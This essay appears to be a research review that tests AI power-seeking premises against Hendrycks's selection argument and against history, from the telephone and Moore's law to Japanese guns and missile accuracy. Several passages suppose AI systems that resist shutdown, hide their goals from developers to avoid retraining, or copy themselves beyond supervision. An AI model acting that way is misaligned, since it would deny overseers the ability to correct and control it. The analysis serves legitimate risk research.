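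It also doesn't follow that AI systems will behave like states. People run states, and people wanted safety and status long before states existed. Rivals in the same situation often want the same things, which gives some support to Goal Realization but isn't much evidence about what an AI system will want after training that no human leader has gone through.

### Selection among AI systems

An AI system might also come to seek power without planning to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour such systems whether or not they work out that power is useful. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection, and argues that AI systems will meet them all:

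- Variation. Companies, armies and private users will want different systems for different jobs.
- Retention. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods, and because systems may learn from each other.
- Differences in fitness. People copy and keep some systems more than others.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. A company is more likely to turn off an AI system that is easy to turn off than one so involved in its daily work that turning it off would be a nuisance. The second system is therefore more likely to be around later and to serve as a model for others. Similarly, a system instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, and will sometimes earn its owner more money. Neither trait requires a system to want to survive or to have any view about power.

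Suppose, for example, that one in a hundred systems is hard to turn off, and that these systems spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation. After 50 generations, they will make up just over half of the total. Now suppose that inspectors remove some of them in every generation. Removing one in eleven cancels the advantage, and removing more than that makes the trait rarer. A small advantage can therefore transform a whole population, but modest, steady screening can prevent this if the inspectors can recognise the trait.

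In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls fitness convergence, which favours somewhat different behaviour. A system that wanted to turn everything into paperclips might have an instrumental reason to take over the world, but Hendrycks thinks it would do badly among rivals without such an obsession. Selection can even favour giving up power, since a system might spread further by giving some of its resources to similar systems, or by sacrificing itself for them, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder. So selection gives less support than one might expect to the idea of a single system that grabs everything.

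Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people without work. By that standard, a cash machine that replaces a bank clerk is selfish too. Competition surely favours this mild kind of selfishness, but evidence for that isn't automatically evidence that competition favours the dangerous kind, in which machines resist control.

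### Dogs, aircraft and the people who choose

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) replies to Hendrycks by comparing AI development with animal breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as for wolves. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But for many breeds, people decided which dogs would have puppies and preferred obedient ones that didn't bite, so the same conditions led to tameness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks establishes selection in the minimal sense but derives selfishness from a narrower kind, in which nobody with foresight does the selecting.

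Their criterion for domestication is control over reproduction. People decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so AI systems count as domesticated. This doesn't make them safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Domestication also comes in degrees. Most cats, for example, choose their own mates. Developers could gradually lose control over AI reproduction by leaving more of the work on each new system to the previous one.

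Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that developers can't easily select against a trait that a system can hide, that it may be too late once people depend on the system, and that a developer who selects for harmlessness may lose to one who doesn't.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry about hidden traits by arguing that a system which conceals its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. But a system could have other motives for hiding. Carlsmith's banana-collecting agents would have a reason to hide their goal from developers who might retrain them, even if they cared only about bananas. That reason comes from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave outside the scope of their paper. If planning systems do reason this way, breeders could end up selecting the ones that are best at pretending,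 and the comparison with dogs would no longer hold, because dogs don't know what their breeders are looking for.

Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Selection would then operate without anyone's approval. People could still have chosen earlier not to let it start, so even this possibility doesn't presuppose determinism. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems would probably direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. But then their future would depend on what planning agents want, which is again the question the paper leaves aside.

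Hendrycks's remaining point, about careless rivals, does depend on something like determinism. Breeders also compete with one another. If a company that screens its systems carefully always loses to one that doesn't, screening will disappear however sincerely people believe in it, and their preferences will have little effect on which systems spread. This is Dafoe's theory applied to AI companies and the governments behind them. But Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure, so he doesn't treat the outcome as fixed. His forecast therefore depends on the soft kind of determinism, which holds only while nobody restrains the competition.

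Boudry and Friederich give two examples in which competition didn't erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and security failures at Pan Am before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected companies to cut corners. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and because engineers don't understand its inner workings as well as they understand a reactor's. But they point out that plant breeders, despite occasionally producing a poisonous potato, bred crops successfully for centuries without knowing anything about genes.

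Airlines compete on safety partly because a crash would harm their own customers. Someone who buys an AI system to run a marketing department may not be harmed when it deceives people, and an army may want a weapon because it is dangerous to others. Competition between sellers will favour safe systems where accidents harm the buyer, or where the law makes the buyer or the seller pay for the damage. Otherwise, a careful developer has to rely on its rivals being careful too.

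## Historical cases cited for determinism

If usefulness and competition shape technology, people working independently should often develop the same machines. Determinists have collected many cases where this happened. They also cite inventions that seem to have remade a society, and technologies that people resisted for a long time and then adopted quickly.

### The same invention twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a cheap way to make aluminium. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. Smelters still use this process. According to Barnett and colleagues, neither man knew of the other's work. The case is an especially good example for determinists because both men arrived at the same method as well as the same product.

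The economic historian Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, accepts that simultaneous inventions happen but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from them. They show that somebody else could have replaced the inventor, given what inventors of the time knew, but not that anyone had to acquire that knowledge. Hall and Héroult relied on the same European chemistry, and on dynamos that had only recently made large currents affordable. Mokyr would therefore ask whether people would have had electric light if the West had never discovered electricity, rather than if Edison had never lived. His answer is basically no. That is a guess that can't be tested, but two people who learned from the same books clearly aren't two independent trials.

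The telephone is a less clear case. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received Alexander Graham Bell's application and, a few hours later, a notice from Elisha Gray that described nearly the same device. Barnett and colleagues list the telephone among discoveries by people who had often never heard of each other. But Hounshell (1981) reports in *Two Paths to the Telephone* that Bell learned of Gray's work in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own because of it. By 1875 each suspected the other of spying. They were also working on the same commercial problem. Telegraph wires could carry only one or two messages at a time, and anyone who found a way to send many could expect to become rich. Both men tried sending several musical tones down one wire and realised that such a wire might also carry a voice.

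Bell's and Gray's transmitters were very similar. In each, the voice moved a needle up and down in a liquid, which varied the current. In Gray's version the current depended on the gap between the needle and an electrode, and in Bell's on how much of a wedge-shaped tip was in the liquid. But the famous coincidence concerns a design that didn't reach the market. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were improved versions of a different instrument, with a magnet and a diaphragm, that Bell had built in 1875.

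Gray, the professional of the two, had worked out by January 1875 that a simple device could transmit speech, but he went back to the telegraph because he thought the telephone had no commercial value. His lawyer later told him that he could still contest Bell's patent but advised against it, as did his financial backer, and Gray gave up. Bell, a teacher of the deaf with a long-standing interest in the voice, carried on against his own backer's advice. A determinist can fairly reply that the telephone arrived anyway, but its usefulness did little to motivate the people best placed to build it, because they didn't believe in it.

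The jet engine has a similar history. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had engines running in 1937. Barnett and colleagues date the first runs to within about a month of each other, though other accounts put von Ohain's later in the year. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant traced the invention to aerodynamic theory, known to engineers in both countries, which implied that aircraft could fly much faster than any propeller could drive them. Whittle's patent had also been public for several years, so it is unclear how independent the two efforts were. The British government had so little interest at first that in 1935 the Air Ministry declined to pay the £5 fee to keep the patent in force.

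### How common duplicates are

The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the normal pattern. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples", and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. He found that the idea was itself a multiple, which scholars had been rediscovering for well over a century.

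Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. A society influences both conditions when it decides which research to fund. Merton also held that all discoveries are multiples "in principle". This is harder to test, because publication discourages others from pursuing the same discovery, so anyone can claim that somebody else would have made it. Unpublished work gives a better test. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, kept many of his results to himself, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. But Cavendish was working on some of the central questions of his day, which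 many other people were also studying.

A list of examples, however long, doesn't show how often duplication happens. Clancy's review, *How common is independent discovery?*, looks for studies that also count discoveries without duplicates. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* checks about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rival inventors. The results differ widely.

| What the researchers examined | What counted as a duplicate | Share |
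|---|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Somebody else got there first | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams working on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine | Two or more papers introducing the term in the same year | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| US patents, 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
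| US patents over a later decade | A similar application that failed | At most about 8% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Any workable description, serious attempt or success by someone else | 55% |
| The same inventions | Two or more successes or near-successes | 38% |

Part of the difference comes from how similar two things have to be to count as the same. Potter's broadest category includes a kind of transistor patented in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, although the earlier inventor almost certainly couldn't have built his. It also includes the steam turbine, although Carl Gustav Patrick De Laval's 1882 turbine was a different type from the one Charles Parsons invented two years later. In a patent dispute, by contrast, two parties claim substantially the same invention. Even among "paper twins", scientific papers that report the same discovery, some pairs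 are more alike than others, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article on research into them.

The protein figures need care because a protein has a structure whether or not anyone looks for it, so two competent teams studying the same protein should find the same structure. Mokyr makes a similar point about America, which would have been in the same place if Columbus had never sailed. A telephone is different because it can be built with several arrangements of magnets, needles and liquids.

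Importance explains another part of the difference. The protein that attracted the most work had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and Potter's list consists entirely of inventions that changed history. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which he suggests for important ideas, it falls to 12%. He concludes that the broad structure of knowledge is robust but that its details are not.

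War is another test, because it keeps researchers from reading each other's work. After 1914, scientists on the two sides cited each other far less, and the subjects of their papers became less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

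Some useful inventions also arrive much later than they could have. Barnett and colleagues write that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, but the Roots of Progress blog post *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* mentions the cotton gin and the bicycle as apparent exceptions. Mokyr adds wheelbarrows, spectacles and barbed wire.

This evidence bears mainly on Possibility, Carlsmith's premise that people will be able to build advanced planning agents. Duplication is most common where many people can see in advance that an idea matters, and many people now think AI agents matter. So if one laboratory gives up, another will probably reach the same general capability. The evidence gives much less reason to expect the second laboratory's system to have the same design or learn the same goals.

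### Civilisations that never met

Whole societies would be a better test than individual inventors, if they really had no contact with each other. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, lists the similar order of inventions on different continents as one of three kinds of evidence that technology's path is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues' main example is Mexico in 1519. Besides the street grids and tax officials already mentioned, both the Aztecs and the Spanish had a concept of zero, dyed cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of octopuses and people, which evolved separately but have much the same parts.

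Fewer of these cases are independent than it seems. Egypt, Mesopotamia and other Old World societies traded and fought with one another, so a technique that appears in several of them may have spread from one. The Americas are the best large test, and their similarities to the Old World are real but loose. The Incas ran a large empire, with taxes and a census, without anything most scholars would call writing. Their officials had to know who owed what, just as Spanish officials did, but they kept their records on knotted cords.

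In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects other societies that don't fit the expected pattern. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, had a powerful ruling hierarchy but no writing system. Neolithic Britons who lived close to subsistence built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. Maas also objects to how people choose their examples. If only societies with cities, monuments and an army count as civilisations, then all civilisations have them by definition.

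A determinist might answer that such societies reached dead ends, and that only the route to the industrial revolution matters. Maas replies that historians still disagree about which earlier steps that revolution needed. Someone who thinks cheap coal was decisive will consider different technologies essential from someone who emphasises the printing press. In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner himself thought technical change before capitalism looked more contingent.

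In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks that history has a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones tend to turn up eventually in some form. This is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture and gives it some support, at least for societies that keep looking for new technologies. The Mexican case also gives some support to Goal Realization, the claim that certain means are useful for many goals. Aztec and Spanish rulers worshipped different gods but both needed grain, revenue and soldiers. However, they were all humans governing farming societies, so they already had much in common.

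### The stirrup

The cases so far concern the first half of determinism, that technology follows its own course. The best-known example of the second half, that technology determines social change, is the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup helped bring about feudalism. A rider without stirrups who hits someone hard with a lance risks falling off. Stirrups hold the rider in place, so the blow has the weight of the galloping horse behind it. White thought the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage in the early eighth century. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so Martel seized church lands and gave them to followers who would fight for him on horseback. On White's account, a class of landholding knights grew out of this arrangement.

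P. H. Sawyer and R. H. Hilton replied a year later in a review, *Technical Determinism*. They objected that White had built a long chain of deductions on scanty evidence. Nobody could date the arrival of stirrups among the Franks precisely, and there was little to show that Martel's horsemen fought in the new way. Later historians have added that the charge with a lance held firmly under the arm seems to have become standard only around the end of the eleventh century, far too late to explain Martel's land grants.

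England is an awkward case for a determinist reading. The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups too, but they generally rode to battle and fought on foot. White knew this, and wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". He thought that the Franks took up the new way of fighting that stirrups made possible, and that the English didn't and lost at Hastings in 1066 as a result. His argument is based on competition, and is compatible with a society ignoring a useful device for centuries.

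Historians of war may be especially prone to this kind of explanation. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (Walton, 2019) warns that they can slip into determinism without noticing, particularly when they write about military revolutions. For AI, the stirrup is most relevant to Disempowerment, the premise that people will fail to correct the problem before they permanently lose power. Forecasts of disempowerment, like White's thesis, infer a new distribution of power from a new capability. The dispute over his thesis is a reason to check every step of that inference, including whether the people who had the device used it as the theory requires.

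### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for 50 years gives about 77 billion, and a laptop chip that Apple released in 2021 had 57 billion.

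Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, considers Moore's law a real case of technological determinism. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), he pointed out that chip density had kept growing at nearly the same pace through decades of political and economic upheaval. He didn't claim that all technology behaves this way, but he thought his colleagues, most of whom rejected determinism, had to explain why society seemed to have so little effect on one of the most important trends of the age.

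In the 1990s, Donald MacKenzie suggested that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a chip maker expects its rivals to double the number of components in two years, it has to plan to do the same, and so do the firms that supply its machines and write software for its chips. When they all succeed, the forecast looks like a law of nature. From the early 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve and by when.

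Evidence about research effort favours MacKenzie. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at a steady rate because companies kept spending more to maintain it, so the steady growth doesn't show that the technology advanced by itself.

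But expectations alone can't explain the trend. Around 2000 the industry also expected clock speeds, the number of steps a chip takes each second, to keep rising quickly, but they levelled off within a few years because faster chips ran too hot. The prophecy about the number of components could be self-fulfilling only because it was physically possible to make them smaller. Ceruzzi is right that no single company or government could easily have changed the trend, but it still depended, as MacKenzie argues, on what thousands of people expected and paid for.

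Forecasts of when people will be able to build advanced AI, which support the possibility premise, often extend trends in computing power. If MacKenzie is right, such a forecast includes a prediction about people, which may be a safe one, that investors and governments will keep paying to sustain the trend.

### Guns in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making their own, and by 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga was winning battles with large numbers of gunners. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by the American writer Noel Perrin, describes what followed as a deliberate retreat from guns. After the Tokugawa family took control of the country, the government began supervising the gunsmiths in 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought this was possible partly because the islands were hard to invade, and partly because a large warrior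 class valued swordsmanship and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman.

Perrin wanted to show that people can give up a powerful technology, and had nuclear weapons in mind. Determinists emphasise how Japan's case ended. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. By 1877 a conscript army with modern rifles was putting down a samurai rebellion. On this reading, Japan could do without better guns only until it faced someone who had them.

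Later research suggests the retreat was much less dramatic. The historian David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), found that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and other animals that ate their crops. The government and the regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. But after the government put down a large rebellion in 1638, in which both sides made heavy use of guns, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, and nobody had much reason to improve the matchlock. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Perrin believed that a society can renounce a weapon, though it is still good evidence that development can stall for a very long time when nobody is under threat.

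The return to military technology also started before Perry. Japanese officials closely followed the news of Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. By the early 1850s the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon in a furnace copied from a Dutch book. Its leaders had seen a neighbour defeated and began to arm before Japan itself was attacked, as Dafoe's theory would predict. But China's own government, which had lost the war, was slower to reform its army, and Korea's rulers kept most foreigners out until the 1870s. All three faced much the same danger, but how quickly each responded depended a great deal on its politics.

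The Japanese case is the closest historical parallel to Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will seek means that would help them. Japan's leaders disagreed bitterly about whether to admit foreigners, but those who wanted to expel them and those who wanted to trade with them could agree to buy cannon. The case also bears on Incentives, because it suggests that restraint is easy while no rival is near and may not last once one appears.

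### Britain's power stations

Japan took up better guns because foreign ships threatened it. Britain built bigger electricity systems during the First World War for a related reason, although the technology was harmless. In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared London with Chicago and Berlin before the war. Engineers in all three cities knew that large stations serving wide areas produced cheaper power. Chicago and Berlin had built such systems, but London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten frequencies. Its local councils valued control over their own supply, and Parliament had passed laws that protected that control.

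During the First World War, Britain's munitions factories needed far more power than the small suppliers could provide. The government encouraged large new stations and had neighbouring systems connected. Many of the stations and connections stayed in use after the war, and the idea of planning supply for whole regions persisted. In 1926 Parliament created a central board to build a national grid, most of which was running by 1933.

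Efficiency alone wasn't enough to overcome local politics in London, where people lived with an inefficient electricity system for decades even though they could see better ones in other cities. The war changed the government's priorities, and the government then changed the rules. Even so, a 1919 law gave the new electricity commissioners few powers to force suppliers to cooperate, and Parliament didn't go further for another seven years. Nobody knows how long the small systems would have lasted without the war.

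This case could again inform the Incentives premise. A country might have good reasons to limit AI agents, as London's councils thought they had for limiting power stations, and then lift the limits in an emergency. If the agents stayed in use afterwards, a decision meant to be temporary would have permanent effects.

### What the cases converge on

Hall and Héroult are the only pair here who clearly converged on a design, and chemistry left them few practical alternatives. In the other cases, people mostly converged on a function, such as sending a voice along a wire, flying faster than a propeller allows or keeping track of taxes, and found several ways to achieve it. The stirrup and Moore's law aren't good examples of convergence. The stirrup case rests on a disputed claim about the effects of a device that societies used differently, and Moore's law is a trend within a single industry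 whose members were watching each other.

Of these cases, only Japan and wartime Britain show people pursuing power because of a threat. They come closest to what the power-seeking argument predicts, and both support the fairly strong claim that a serious threat can overturn long-standing limits on a technology within a few years. But governments made those decisions, and they already wanted to survive and had armies to equip. Neither case shows whether something without those goals would acquire them. China's slower response suggests that even a government with every reason to seek power may do so late.

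## Historical cases cited for social shaping

Critics of determinism have also collected historical cases. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie describes the usual method as finding a point where people could have chosen differently, then finding out why they chose as they did. Some cases show contingency in form, because another design would have done the same job. Others show contingency in timing, or in whether people sought a capability at all. The most relevant cases for Goal Pursuit would be those in which people passed up a useful capability, but few people write histories of such cases.

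### The bicycle

In the 1870s the fashionable bicycle in Britain had a front wheel up to five feet high. The pedals turned this wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. The rider sat almost on top of the wheel and could easily go over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the bicycle's danger, while many women and older men avoided riding it.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the bicycle to apply a method from the sociology of science to technology. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that the same kinds of causes should explain both true and false beliefs. A historian who looks for social reasons why some physicists believed in N-rays, which don't exist, should also look for social reasons why physicists believed in X-rays, which do. Similarly, a historian can't explain a bicycle's success just by saying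 that it worked, but must also explain why people came to agree on what counted as working.

The method has three main concepts:

- Relevant social groups are sets of people who see a device in the same way. For the high-wheeler, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.
- Interpretive flexibility means that these groups can understand one device quite differently. The same high-wheeler was an exciting machine to some people and an unsafe one to others, so they wanted different improvements.
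- Closure is the end of the dispute, when most people start to take one design for granted.

Closure can happen when people find a new use for a proposed solution. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced his air tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't much mind vibration. Then cyclists found that air tyres were faster, and the racers wanted them too. By the end of the 1890s, "a bicycle" meant a low machine with a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

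The form of the bicycle was open for about twenty years, but the physical world also helped to settle it. Once manufacturers could fit a reliable chain and gears, a small wheel could go as fast as a large one, so the main reason for the high wheel disappeared. Bijker later wrote that machines work because the relevant groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this underplays the material world. The pneumatic tyre supports their view, since it rolls better over cobbles than a solid tyre whether or not people accept it. Most bicycles still have the basic form of the 1890s, as a determinist would expect.

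The tyre is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because people who wanted comfort and people who wanted to win races both ended up buying it.

### Winner's criticism

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked this kind of study in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He complained that constructivists carefully explain where a technology came from but show little interest in what it does to people. He also objected that they look mainly at groups that took part in the dispute, leaving out people who lacked the power to take part and the question of who kept them out. He added that the method gives no basis for judging whether a technology is good or bad.

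MacKenzie and Wajcman accept the point about missing groups. Historians often identify the relevant groups by noting who appears in documents about a device, and women, ethnic minorities and manual workers may not appear even when the device affects them greatly. MacKenzie and Wajcman admit they have no formula for solving this. *The Social Construction of Technology*, an article on structural influences, is an attempt to address this problem with ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations.

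Winner's best-known example is the low bridges that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, put over the parkways on Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet high. Winner argued that Moses wanted to keep poor people, who travelled by bus, away from his park at Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the rules already banned buses from the parkways, so the bridges may have made little difference. MacKenzie uses the example to illustrate why contingency matters, since Moses's prejudices can explain the low bridges only if he could have built higher ones.

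Winner's criticism limits what one can conclude from any case of social shaping. A technology can depend on choices and still be beyond the control of most of the people who live with it. When a government floods a valley for a reservoir, for example, it could have chosen another valley, but the villagers may have had no say.

### Machine tools

Power, in the sense of control over people, is central to the historian David Noble's study of American factories, *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the machines that cut metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them on tape, so the instructions no longer came from the shop floor.

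Numerical control won. It had a technical advantage for the complicated shapes in aircraft, and the US Air Force paid for much of its development. But Noble argued that managers also preferred it because it weakened skilled, unionised machinists, who could slow or stop production. MacKenzie quotes an engineer who had worked on both systems as saying that with numerical control, "control over the process is placed firmly in the hands of management".

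Noble concluded that capitalists have always pursued profit as a means to domination. MacKenzie thinks this can't be right, because a firm that put control ahead of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it from competition. Many American machine-tool makers later lost out to Japanese firms that cared less about controlling their workers, and military money had arguably protected the Americans until then. On MacKenzie's account, managers wanted profit but couldn't calculate which system would earn more, so they used a rule of thumb that favoured machines over workers. In a survey published in 1968, one engineer said that "if the cost comparison favored labor but we were close, I would mechanize anyway".

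In the terms of the AI debate, Noble treats control over workers as a final goal, while MacKenzie treats it as an instrumental one. MacKenzie's version is in some ways more worrying, because it implies that people can keep seeking control out of habit after it stops being profitable. It also includes a remedy, since firms with this habit eventually lost out to competitors.

Workers sometimes got the machine they preferred. In the late nineteenth century, British newspaper and book printers could choose between several typesetting machines. The historian Cynthia Cockburn found that the Linotype, which became dominant, threatened the skilled men who had set type by hand less than the others did. According to MacKenzie, the Linotype kept typesetting as a single job, whereas the rival Hattersley machine split it into parts that employers could give to lower-paid workers. The men's union then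 campaigned to keep women out of the work.

Both cases show that the form of the technology was contingent. Employers wanted to cut metal and set type faster, and some machine would have let them do it, but who would control that machine depended on the balance of power.

### Refrigerators and keyboards

Ruth Schwartz Cowan's essay *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum* (1985) is about a choice between two machines that both worked. An electric refrigerator uses a motor to compress a fluid, which cools as it expands. A gas refrigerator uses a small flame to drive ammonia out of water, and the ammonia cools the cabinet as it evaporates. The gas machine had no moving parts, so it was silent and had little that could break. Two Swedish students designed a good one in the early 1920s, and the company Servel began selling it in America a few years later.

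Servel's rivals included General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse, which could spend far more on development and advertising. General Electric also had a special reason to promote electric refrigerators. These refrigerators run day and night, so each sale increased the demand for electricity, and power companies bought their generators from General Electric. Servel stopped making refrigerators in the 1950s.

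Cowan shows that money and corporate interests can help to decide between two workable designs. It is less clear that the gas refrigerator would have won a fair contest, since it used more energy and a badly adjusted burner could give off carbon monoxide. Some hotel minibars still use the same principle because it is quiet. The companies disagreed about the form of the refrigerator but agreed that households would want cold food.

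The economic historian Paul David made a stronger claim about keyboards in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), that a whole society can get stuck with an inferior design. The makers of early typewriters arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Jamming later stopped being a problem, but the arrangement stayed. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In a passage that MacKenzie quotes, David also suggested that a system could beat its rivals merely because buyers expected it to.

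David's evidence that QWERTY was inferior included 1940s US Navy tests of August Dvorak's keyboard layout. The tests suggested that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within about ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy had compared the groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the tests. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than those who spent the time practising on QWERTY.

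Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a much better alternative exists, somebody can profit from getting people to switch, for example by selling it below cost at first. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that this makes people unlikely to stay stuck with a clearly worse design. But they think both sides underestimate how hard it can be to tell which technology is better. When nobody knows, the safe choice is to improve what one already has, so early accidents can have lasting effects even though nobody is making a mistake.

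QWERTY is therefore a good example of contingency in a technology's form, but a poor example of people being trapped by it. The form also hardly matters here, since an office can do the same work with the letters in another order.

### Missile accuracy

People have always wanted to keep food cold, so the history of refrigerators is little evidence about whether people will seek power. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines a case where the goal itself is in question. Nuclear missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s. MacKenzie argues that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. Particular organisations had to make accuracy a goal, even though it is natural to assume that armed forces will always want weapons that hit what they aim at.

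Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. For a warhead with explosive yield Y, the ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile in a concrete silo, is roughly proportional to

Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the CEP multiplies this figure by four. The same improvement from a bigger explosion would require eight times the yield. The first Polaris missiles, which went to sea on American submarines in 1960, had a CEP of about two nautical miles. Trident II, which entered service in 1990, has a CEP of roughly a hundred metres.

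However, the formula matters only for destroying silos, because a nuclear warhead that lands a mile from the centre of a city will still destroy much of it. Strategists call attacks on cities countervalue and attacks on military targets counterforce, and the American services disagreed about which to prepare for. Air Force planners favoured counterforce from the beginning. According to The New York Review of Books, people who took part in their planning in the 1950s recalled more than 20,000 targets, all military or industrial.

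The US Navy planned to hide its Polaris missiles in submarines that no enemy could find, and to threaten Soviet cities with them. Spinardi (1990) explains in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* that Polaris was secure but inaccurate, which suited this strategy. The Navy office in charge cared more about having a reliable missile on time than about accuracy. It also had a political reason not to compete with the Air Force on accuracy, because a force with a different role was easier to justify to its funders.

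#### Who wanted accuracy

Long-range missiles mostly use inertial guidance. Onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measure movement, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate the missile's position without any outside signal. Charles Stark Draper, who led a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent decades making such instruments more precise. He first had to convince people that inertial navigation was possible, since the physicist George Gamow had argued that it wasn't. He then had to find customers who would pay for precision that few others needed, and he found them mainly in the Air Force.

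Airlines also used inertial navigation. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie contrasts the missile designers with the makers of aircraft systems, who settled for an error of about a nautical mile per hour of flight and worked on making their products cheaper, smaller and more reliable. If the technology naturally developed toward greater accuracy, both groups should have pursued it. France and China also put much less effort into making their missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. They had too few missiles to destroy the Soviet or American force, so there was little point in hitting a few silos precisely.

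Much of the inaccuracy of submarine-launched missiles came from the crew not knowing exactly where they were at launch. A missile can correct for some of this by sighting a star during flight. Engineers proposed such a system for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, but the Navy cancelled the system. Attitudes changed in the 1970s, when James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted the option of limited strikes on military targets. Supporters of counterforce inside the Navy gained influence, and the government funded a programme to improve accuracy. Trident II used star sightings and could threaten hardened targets about as well as the Air Force's best missile.

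People who feared that accurate missiles could make it tempting to strike first might have done more to prevent them. MacKenzie writes that they often felt unable to object because they assumed that greater accuracy was inevitable and that no arms-control agreement could stop it. Their failure to object then helped make it possible. He suspected the same kind of self-fulfilling prophecy behind Moore's law, but in the missile case it worked through people who disliked the result.

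#### Was power sought as a matter of course?

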